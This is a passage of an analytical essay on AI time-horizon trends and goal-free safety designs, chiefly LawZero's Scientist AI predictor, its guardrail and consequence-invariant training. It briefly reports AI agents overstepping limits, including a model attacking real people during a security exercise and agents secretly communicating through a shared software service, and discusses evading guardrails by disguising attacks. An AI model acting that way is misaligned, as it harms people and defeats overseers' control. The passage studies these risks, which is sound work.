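The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

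In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount would not affect how well the horizons correlate with general capability.

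Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied item response theory to results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easier range.

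### How well general capability predicts the horizon

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) showed that ordinary benchmarks contain much of the information needed to predict how well a model will perform as an agent. The researchers condensed the scores of about 100 public models into a few underlying capability dimensions. They could then accurately predict the agent performance of models such as GPT-4, although none of the benchmarks they used for the prediction tested models as agents.

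Epoch AI's index, which has a single dimension, gives a similar result. Five points on the index originally matched about one doubling of METR's horizon. The news site Aigazine reports that the index accounted for 92% of the variation in measured horizons (an R² of 0.92). *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* finds a closer fit between horizons and Anthropic's own version of the index, with an R² above 0.99.

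The relation is this close partly because the models compared were released years apart, as is also true for other benchmarks. If the relation is linear with the same scatter everywhere, an R² of 0.92 would fall to about 0.56 among models whose index values spread only a third as widely. The index would still be informative about models of one generation, but two models with equal values could differ considerably as agents.

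According to Aigazine, Epoch AI's index implied time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025. METR's first measurement for Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, almost twice the prediction. Lee's figures imply about six hours for GPT-5.2, which he describes as the leader until Opus 4.6, so the index's ranking of Gemini first was also wrong. Errors of this size are well within METR's margin of uncertainty, but the one for Opus 4.5 also matches the "Claudiness" component, which reflects Claude models doing better at agentic work than their general level would suggest.

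Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using data up to mid-2025. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, although they were growing about as fast. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures in one benchmark of such tasks.

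A gap that large is compatible with a general factor. Standardising the scores removes differences in level between tests, so computer use could lag two years behind mathematics and still correlate strongly with it. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but those data came from Tesla's driving software. Since that software is not a language model, the data cannot show whether one model's abilities rise together.

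Models had horizons of the same order on science questions as in programming. This similarity matters more for plans that avoid agency, because answering a science question requires no actions in the world. A long horizon is therefore evidence that a model can do difficult work, but only sometimes evidence that it can do the work of an agent. On some benchmarks the measure isn't meaningful at all. Models answer questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, presumably because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question.

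### Horizons on real work in late 2026

By late 2026, METR's original tasks had become too easy to measure the leading models, and commentators began to infer time horizons from capability indices instead. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites one such estimate, Benjamin Todd's 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. These estimates assume that the old relation between index and horizon still holds, so they can't be used to test whether it does.

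AI companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, using each range's geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This horizon doubles every five months, much like METR's trend, but the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the table, but Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on capability indices are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

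A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points on Epoch AI's index, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Some of this difference comes from how hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a threefold difference. METR's tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, while OpenAI's researchers may set vague or even impossible ones, and Naam could only partly adjust for this.

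The success rate also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR revised its time horizon measure in November to include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.

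One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. If so, part of long-horizon ability comes from separate training, as in Burnham's contingent world, rather than from general capability. But the resulting models have the wrong mix of abilities for a goal-free adviser. They can carry out long, well-defined tasks but are less good at judging which tasks are worth doing. The adviser would need that judgment and could leave the tasks themselves to others.

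### The argument that hard tasks require goals

All of this concerns ability. The claim that strong problem-solvers will also have goals needs a separate argument, and Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett give a detailed one in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). They have in mind AI that could greatly speed up new science, on the scale of curing cancer. In outline:

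1. Developers can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. The work will run into many obstacles of kinds that the system did not meet in training.
3. A system that reaches the outcome anyway must be choosing its actions for their effect on that outcome.
4. Training that rewards outward behaviour gives developers only loose control over which outcomes the system ends up pursuing.

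They conclude that a system able to do the science will probably pursue some goal that its developers did not want.

Nobody can write out the steps of an unsolved problem, but the outcome a system pursues can be confined to a narrow domain. A mathematician can ask for a proof that a computer program will accept, and every obstacle to finding one is mathematical. AlphaGo chooses moves only for their effect on the game. Curing cancer is different because the outcome involves laboratories, patients and regulators. Developers could divide such a project into confined questions, such as which molecules bind to a given protein, but someone would still have to choose the questions and combine the answers. METR's longest tasks are long because nobody can split them up so easily.

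When unexpected obstacles call for a new plan, the planner doesn't have to be the one that acts. A person could ask a model for a plan, try it, report what went wrong and ask again. The person would set the goal and carry out the plans, and the model would only do the planning. Code outside the model can do the person's job. METR tests models by connecting them to a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and passes results back and forth, so the "agents" with long horizons are already combinations of a model and ordinary software.

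Moving the goal into a scaffold lets people read, change or delete it, which they can't do with a goal buried in a network's connections. But a model and a scaffold that together overcome every obstacle are an agent, even if neither would be one alone. If the written goal is to raise a company's profits, the best plan may involve fraud, and a scaffold that carries out every proposal will carry out that one too. Replacing the scaffold with a person helps only if that person understands the plans well enough to reject bad ones.

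Gillen and Barnett's strongest point is that a system's success despite new obstacles is hard to explain unless it chooses some of its actions by their effects. A system that only repeated familiar routines would fail when those routines stopped working. But this shows only that the system pursues the outcome during the task. A chess player works out the opponent's best plan while hoping that it fails, so planning for a goal doesn't require having it. A language model could plan a drug trial in one conversation and a wedding in the next without keeping either aim afterwards.

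This reply gets weaker as tasks get longer. An assigned goal lasts as long as its task, and during that time the system has the usual reasons to keep running and gather resources. The danger is small if the task takes ten minutes and a person then looks at the result, but over a three-month task an assigned goal is almost as persistent as a lasting one. A brief goal can also lead to harm, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people in July 2026 while working through a security exercise.

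Gillen and Barnett must still get from a model's ability to pursue outcomes to a disposition to pursue them when nobody has asked. For this they need only show that the available training methods tend to produce planning and goals together, even if the two can be separated in principle. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes this plausible, because it strengthens whatever led to the reward, which might include persistence, a habit of getting around restrictions or an interest in the reward itself. But it would also strengthen a disposition to do exactly what the instructions ask, if developers rewarded that reliably. Which disposition a model acquires is an empirical question. A good test would compare two models that plan equally well, only one of which had reinforcement learning on long tasks, and measure how often each pursues aims that nobody gave it.

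### Tools and agents

An older version of the dispute began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool. Like Google Maps, it would calculate and display the best option, and a person would decide what to do. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their owners.

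The claim about intelligence rests on the value of choosing what to learn and what to think about. A system that can act may decide which calculation to run next, which data to train on, which experiment to try or how to redesign its own network. Suppose a chemist has a million possible doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that works. The chemist can find it in 20 tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Testing doses at random, without repeats, would take hundreds of thousands of tests on average.

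The example supports Gwern's claim that choosing helps, but it also shows that choosing may need little agency. A few lines of code can find the middle of a range, with no goal beyond the current search. Similarly, a model that decides what to consider next in its chain of thought is doing a kind of goal-directed search, because it selects steps for their effect on the answer, but those effects stay inside the calculation. Choosing experiments for a laboratory is closer to ordinary agency, because the choices use up money and materials and may put people at risk. A designer could let a system direct its own reasoning but require a person's approval for anything outside it. The Scientist AI proposal is an attempt to draw roughly this boundary.

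Human approval takes time, and Gwern's economic argument is stronger on this point. A job might take a person ten hours, including one hour of decisions that the person wants to keep making. An AI system that works twice as fast would do the other nine hours' work in 4.5 hours, so the job would take 5.5 hours in all, compared with 5 if the system also made the decisions. With a system 50 times as fast as a person, the job would take about 71 minutes if the person made the decisions and 12 minutes if the system did. As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and a competitor gains more by dropping it.

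Demand for agents is already strong. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months, though they are not typical buyers because they work for a company that makes such agents. The same report describes people as still central to the work, as one would expect when agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

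These buyers pay for planning, persistence and the means to act on goals they assign. They have no use for a system with lasting goals of its own, and good reason to avoid one, since it might neglect their work. Commercial pressure therefore works against the plan's limits on action much more directly than against its ban on lasting goals. It also gives developers a reason to train on ever longer tasks with less supervision, and if any part of training instils lasting goals, this kind of training is likely to do so.

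## The Scientist AI proposal for a predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build a highly capable AI system that has no goals. Its design, Scientist AI, is the most developed plan for high capability without agency. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its estimates. Separate software would take any action.

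Bengio and colleagues based their 2025 proposal on the claim that removing any one component of agency (intelligence, goals or the means to act) would prevent most disasters in which people lose control of an AI system. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a chess program that prefers winning to losing has a goal, and so does a classifier that gives one category double weight for no reason in the data.

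*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the proposal mathematically and argues that it is safe if certain assumptions hold.

### From text to probabilities

A language model learns to write what people would write, which may include imitating their goals and deceptions. Scientist AI would instead learn from statements that are true or false. To produce them, software would first put all text through *contextualisation*, which turns most of it into records of who claimed what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data would record that Company X made this statement on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, results of completed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

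A neural network called the *Predictor* learns from these records. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Training moves these estimates towards the *Bayesian posterior*,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *D*ₙ is the set of *n* records and *P*₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities before any data. The prior covers a vast range of causal explanations of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Each record then shifts probability towards the explanations that made it likely. Given the prior and the data, every question has exactly one correct answer, which leaves the Predictor no room to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, although they can still be wrong if the data are poor.

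On most subjects there are many claims and few verified facts. A second trained model, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. If someone has claimed X, one of its proposals must be that X is true. The Predictor estimates the probability of each proposal, and training improves these estimates according to how well the proposals explain the records. If a drug damages the liver, for example, that one fact explains hospital reports, research papers and lawsuits by people who have never met. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn such facts because they explain the data more briefly than a separate reason for every claim.

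The rest of the system is a scaffold, which sends questions to the Predictor, runs any tools and releases the answers. It includes a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to determine whether to withhold an answer or block an action.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a hospital technician wants to know whether a software update will crash the records system. The statement *y* is "If the hospital installs the update tonight, the records system will crash tomorrow". The context *x* describes the hospital's equipment and records that Company X called the update safe. The numbers in this example are invented.

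The Explainer proposes the statement that the update is safe for this equipment. Without the company's announcement, the Predictor would have given that a probability of 70%. It has also learned that companies call safe updates safe 95% of the time, and unsafe ones 60% of the time. The probability that the update is safe is then

(0.7 × 0.95)/(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.79.

The Predictor puts the chance of a crash at 1% if the update is safe and 40% if it is not, so

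*Q*(*y* | *x*) = 0.79 × 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.40 = 0.09.

The answer is 9%. A system that treated the announcement as a fact would have answered 1%. In practice the Explainer would propose several sets of statements, and the system would average the results. The technician could read the statements to see how the system reached 9%.

Before releasing the answer, the guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event *H* with and without the release:

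logit *Q*(*H* | do(release)) − logit *Q*(*H* | do(withhold)),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold *α*, say 0.5. Let *H* be harm to a patient through a failure of the hospital's computers. A warning of a 9% risk makes a careless installation less likely, so the scaffold releases it. An intruder might instead ask whether a certain fault gives access to the records. If a truthful answer would raise the probability of *H* from 0.3% to 1.2%, the log-odds would rise by 1.4 and the scaffold would withhold it.

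Many small risks could still add up. With a threshold of 0.05, each answer could raise the odds of harm by about 5%, and a hundred such answers could multiply the odds by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, for the deployment as a whole. They suggest dividing the allowed risk among the answers but leave the method to future work. People also have to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand an AI optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their proposal, only the guardrail uses the definition, and training does not reward the Predictor for getting around it.

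### Consequence-invariant training

The plan depends on *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence how developers update it. Developers may penalise the Predictor if the probability it gives a future event differs from the one that past data support, but they must not reward it because the event happened or because they expect its answer to bring about something they want.

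This rules out reinforcement learning from human preferences, which rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it. It also rules out reinforcement learning on long tasks when the reward depends on the results of the model's actions, such as a higher profit or a repaired website. The proposal even bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on how well each version's answers turned out after release.

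The 2025 proposal allows some kinds of reward. It suggests a method that learns to generate hypotheses in proportion to a reward, which would measure how well they explain the data. The system could also learn which tools to use, provided that success means better predictions. Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a computer check is a borderline case, because the reward depends both on the model's own output and on a mathematical fact that the model cannot change.

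The rule allows later training runs to include records of what happened after earlier answers, as ordinary data, but those outcomes must not determine which Predictors developers build next. This second part would be hard to follow, because a developer whose Predictor had given disastrous advice would want to change the design. Many such changes could gradually favour Predictors with particular effects on the world.

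The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any relabelling *σ* of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in a future fair coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if

*ν*(*σQ*ₜ | *σQ*ₜ₋₁) = *ν*(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁),

where *Q*ₜ is the Predictor after *t* steps and *ν* is the probability of moving from one Predictor to the next. A training process that favoured Predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this test, because the relabelled process would favour tails.

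Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's announced forecast sets the probability of a move up, between 25% and 75%. To steer the number towards 5, a Predictor would have to push it up whenever it was below 5. But if a symmetrical Predictor pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down at −3, away from the target. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and exact mirror images may be hard to find for outcomes such as a company's survival. Bengio and colleagues leave open how closely the formal definition matches the informal rule, and accept that outsiders could hardly test for it by observing the Predictor's behaviour.

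### The safety bound

The ideal Predictor has no goals, but training produces only approximations to it, and some of those could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, compared with never answering at all. Their theorem states that at every step of training

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

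The proposal defines these quantities by grouping all possible Predictors by training loss, a measure of how far each is from the ideal. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R*_shell were one in a trillion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

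The proof takes a few lines, but the result depends on its assumptions. Both quantities must be small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would steer it towards dangerous Predictors. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that even the ideal Predictor would be safe with the guardrail in place.

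According to the Scientist AI proposal, *R*_shell is likely to be small because serious harm would require many underestimates of risk that fit together. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Gradually harming 100 healthy users might require the Predictor to wrongly judge 100 harmful replies safe for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

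An appendix gives a similar geometric argument. One can picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are 1,000 dimensions and the harm depends on ten of them, an arrow in a random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in those ten. The chance that it has 10% or more there is less than one in 10¹⁷, and this chance falls exponentially as both numbers of dimensions grow in proportion.

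Real networks do not make errors in random directions. A single misconception, such as that flattery does no harm, could cause all 10,000 of the chatbot mistakes. If one Predictor in 1,000 at some level of loss had it, *R*_shell would be at least 0.001. The general capability factor captures shared variation, which is a reason to expect errors to be connected. Comparing Predictors with equal loss removes much of that variation, because they are about equally good overall, but not misconceptions confined to one subject. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound could fail if harmful errors lie in directions in which networks vary easily.

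The proposal includes a search for dangerous Predictors among many trained networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. A weaker result, which does not depend on *C*_bad, is that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the ideal one and becomes as safe as the ideal would be. This result does not guarantee safety at any particular stage before then.

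### Capability without goal-directedness

In another appendix, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive AI system must be an agent because it has to run experiments, gather information and use tools. They reply that the scaffold or people can do these things. The scaffold may search a database or run a simulation if the result will improve the current prediction. Any new document must go through contextualisation first. The Predictor may use records of past tool use to learn what a tool is likely to return. If developers trained the Predictor itself on the effects of its tool use, the safety argument would no longer apply.

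According to the 2025 proposal, choosing experiments does not require a goal-directed network either. The scaffold could list possible experiments, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each result would be under each hypothesis, and recommend the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty most.

This shows where a system's actions and goals could be located, but not how capable the Predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues make a separate claim, still untested, that their design would keep all of a language model's ability to predict text. Any prediction about text can be turned into a true-or-false question, such as whether the next word of a document is "liver". A Predictor that answered all such questions well would predict text as well as a language model does, and they argue that it could do so with the same kind of network, data and computing power. If general ability comes mainly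 from learning to predict text, as Pachocki believes, Scientist AI should have it. In the threshold model, *c* would then be close to 0, because removing the goals would barely reduce capability.

If it is right, though, the Predictor would also be able to predict what a skilled planner or liar would write next. Because the Predictor must predict the effects of its own answers, it would also need much of the factual knowledge that situational awareness involves, even though the 2025 proposal describes the design as having no built-in situational awareness. Scientist AI would therefore have a full set of abilities without the disposition to pursue goals. The positive correlations among benchmark scores are little evidence against this kind of separation, but anyone who could elicit the unwanted abilities could still use them.

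### Self-fulfilling predictions

A published forecast can change what it forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. If the AI announces 10%, investors hold back and the forecast is accurate, but if it announces 90%, they invest and that forecast is accurate too. A forecast of 80% would also be accurate, though only precariously. An AI free to choose among these accurate answers could therefore influence whether the startup succeeds.

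The 2025 proposal would avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or its answer had no effect. Heitzig objects that the founder does read the answer, so it would describe a world she is not in. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. An announcement *q* is consistent if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*)).

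Each of these estimates has a single correct value, so the Predictor still has no choice to make. The scaffold picks among the consistent announcements using written rules, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. People can inspect these rules, but the rules still affect whether the startup succeeds.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the AI report a range. Suppose the startup would have a 40% chance if the AI gave no answer. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it again, and so on down to 10%. If investors' reaction to a range always lies between their reactions to the single numbers in it, Heitzig's rule gives a range of 10% to 40%. A variant that covers every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%. The narrower range leaves out the futures in which the company does well, and the founder would learn very little from the wider one.

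### Agency inside the Predictor and on top of it

Training could also produce a network with a goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would be dangerous only if it led to a pattern of wrong answers about harm. Training penalises wrong answers, and the safety bound is meant to show that such patterns are rare. A scheme worked out through the Explainer's statements would also be visible to anyone who read them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may hold beliefs that it never puts into words, so reading the statements is an incomplete check.

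The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. But a system without memory can still store information in its surroundings. Lu and Bengio describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during tests in 2026, although each was supposed to work alone. The agents began by leaving notes in a shared service for installing software. The guardrail's questions to the Predictor may include a history of earlier questions, which could also carry information from one question to the next.

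A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent by building a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for what a skilled agent would do next and carries out the answers. The 2025 proposal recommends using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, together with laws and treaties, because technical measures alone cannot prevent misuse. For example, whoever runs the system could turn off even a reliable guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the Predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents.

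### Contextualisation without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no working method for it. Software would have to sort an enormous amount of text into claims and facts and attach the right source and date to each claim. The obvious tool today is a language model, but its training might have given it the faults that the plan is meant to avoid. The design treats text as a claim unless it clearly qualifies as a fact, because mistaking a claim for a fact could teach the Predictor something false, while the opposite mistake only loses some information.

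The Predictor might also learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "people say that X is true", because it would see few verified facts outside science. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must always consider whether a claim is true, and that a wrong interpretation would conflict with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. They regard this as a premise to test, using pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask if something was claimed or if it is true. For example, the Predictor should be confident that tobacco companies said in 1954 that their products were not injurious to health, and equally confident that the statement was false.

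### What the plan gives up

Much of current models' ability to do long tasks may come from training that the plan forbids, since Kaplan's figures suggest that reinforcement learning after pretraining adds a lot of capability. Without a substitute for that training, Scientist AI might know as much as the leading models but be far worse at long tasks.

Part of that ability is skill in step-by-step reasoning, which the Explainer might supply, since it learns to find intermediate statements that improve predictions. Another part is skill in carrying out a task, such as noticing that a command has failed and trying a different one. The Predictor could learn about this skill from records of other agents at work, which the design permits as data, but using the knowledge would be slow. A scaffold that considered 20 possible actions at each of 300 steps would need 6,000 predictions, while a trained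 agent would act 300 times. Considering every pair of consecutive actions at each step would take 120,000 predictions.

The loss would matter least for forecasting and proposing hypotheses, which depend more on judgment than on execution. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, a customer who wants a program written might find an accurate and safe Predictor much less useful than an agent.

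It could matter more for the guardrail, because the 2025 proposal requires the Predictor to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out. But an agent skilled at hacking might disguise an attack as routine maintenance, and the Predictor would need extensive knowledge of hacking to recognise it. A well-calibrated Predictor that couldn't distinguish the two would give an uncertain estimate. A guardrail with a cautious threshold would then block the attack along with much legitimate maintenance, giving the operator a reason to loosen the threshold.

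### Progress by late 2026

No results from a trained Scientist AI appear to be public as of early December 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. In September the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

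The 2025 proposal was to make an early guardrail by further training an existing model, and to build the full system from scratch later. The early version would be quicker to build, but it would inherit abilities, and possibly goals, from the training that the full design avoids. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that a predictor can become highly capable without that training. Stronger evidence would come from training a Scientist AI and an ordinary language model from scratch, with the same text and computing power, and comparing their abilities.

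## Whether narrow systems can do the work these plans need

Scientist AI would keep a full range of abilities and remove the goals. Another approach narrows the abilities, so that a system is excellent at useful work but too weak elsewhere to be dangerous. Such systems already exist, but they do very different work from what the safety plans need.

### Systems that excel in one field

The clearest examples of AI systems with some abilities and not others are the chess and Go programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked on this problem for about 50 years.

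The tasks made such narrow skill possible. A chess position contains everything a player needs to know, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. Feedback can also be automated. A program can check who has won a game, so AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, could learn by playing millions of games against itself. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades, a collection of solved problems that few fields can match. A program could compare each of its predictions with the measured structure.

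Studies of the general factor don't include AlphaFold or AlphaGo because neither program could take most of the tests. AlphaFold, for example, outputs the positions of atoms.

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early general case for specialised systems in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become superhuman in every field as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, without any single agent that does everything. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark argue that narrow tools should be easier to keep under control, because a system needs many different skills to operate on its own in the world.

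They also point out that the trend has been toward more general models. The best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. One possible reason is that some narrow skills are very hard to learn alone. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty with an artificial task, in which a network was given a string of 0s and 1s and had to determine whether the number of 1s in 16 particular positions was odd or even. None of 40 networks trained only on this task had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included four simpler tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned it.

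The task is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues say, and self-driving software works without broad training on text. The extra training was also not very broad, since each simpler task was a component of the hard one. A system for forecasting elections might need training in history, economics and psychology, but probably not in organic chemistry.

A developer could also train a broad model and cut it down afterwards. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model with about a billion parameters and retrained the rest on Python code. The reduced model predicted code better than models of the same size trained from scratch on the same amount of data. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that skill at Python has no clear location in the network. Michaud and colleagues did not test what the reduced model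 could still do outside Python.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought wants governments to regulate large AI models according to what they are intended to do. An international project would have a monopoly on training any AI that uses more than a set amount of computation and is intended to automate AI research, design chips or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other large models. They might have to get a permit and accept oversight, or they might be free to proceed as long as the model did not meaningfully advance the automation of AI research. Forethought considers the permit system more restrictive and the alternative riskier.

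It predicts that either rule would be enforceable, because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test a model's abilities at intervals during training, and some could work inside the companies. Companies would risk severe penalties if they broke the rule, and could still make large profits from other kinds of AI if they obeyed it.

Governments would also pay for abilities that help society respond to rapid change. Forethought lists forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that benefit all sides, and teaching. Grants, prizes and advance promises to buy could encourage their development. Rival countries would also gain from some of these tools, since a system that finds good treaties helps both signatories. A country with access to such tools would have less reason to race. The hope is to reach "narrow superintelligence"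 in these fields, as in chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive.

The comparison with chess is weak because the useful fields are open-ended and hard to score. Forecasting comes closest, since its questions eventually have answers and developers can train a model on past events that it has not read about. But to predict whether a trade dispute will end, a forecaster may need to know about tariffs, the leaders' personalities and next year's elections, and nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. Policy analysis has much poorer feedback, since results take years and nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done. Ethical questions often have no agreed answer. In negotiation, both sides may accept a deal that is bad for one of them, so reaching a deal is not a reliable measure of success.

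A system that did this work well would therefore need wide knowledge and good general reasoning, and would probably score high on the general factor. The abilities it needs also overlap with dangerous ones. For example, Forethought wants forecasting systems to predict for decision-makers which AI capabilities are coming next, which requires detailed knowledge of AI research.

Understanding research is still different from doing it. An automated researcher has to write and repair large programs, run experiments for days and notice when they go wrong, and a forecaster doesn't need these skills. The proposal could work if developers can keep broad understanding separate from the skill of carrying out research, which requires much less than building a forecaster that knows nothing about AI. The separation may not last, though. Forethought acknowledges that other people might turn a permitted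 model into a prohibited one with further training, and a forecaster with broad knowledge would be a good starting point.

### Narrow improvements in the AI 2040 roadmap

An alignment roadmap connected with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes a related assumption. The *AI 2040* scenario recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, while the roadmap considers less favourable conditions, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company would stop raising general capability once its AI systems were nearly able to take over safety research. It would then use its remaining lead to make the systems trustworthy and, where necessary, to make "narrow improvements" to their abilities that leave general ability unchanged.

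Conceptual research that is hard to check, including philosophy and much of AI safety, is the weakness most likely to need such improvement. The roadmap suggests having models practise on problems that look uncheckable to the model but people can check. For example, a model could try to rediscover unpublished results, or design a rocket without any tests, and people would then build the rocket to see whether it flies.

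In the threshold model from earlier, a narrow improvement raises *s*_A, the part of ability A that is specific to it, and leaves the general factor *f* alone. Suppose that *f* is 6, both loadings are 1, the work needs A to be 10, and B becomes dangerous at 7. Narrow training has to add 4 to A. If a share *t* of this gain spills over into B, then

B = 6 + 4*t*,

which stays below 7 only if *t* is less than a quarter.

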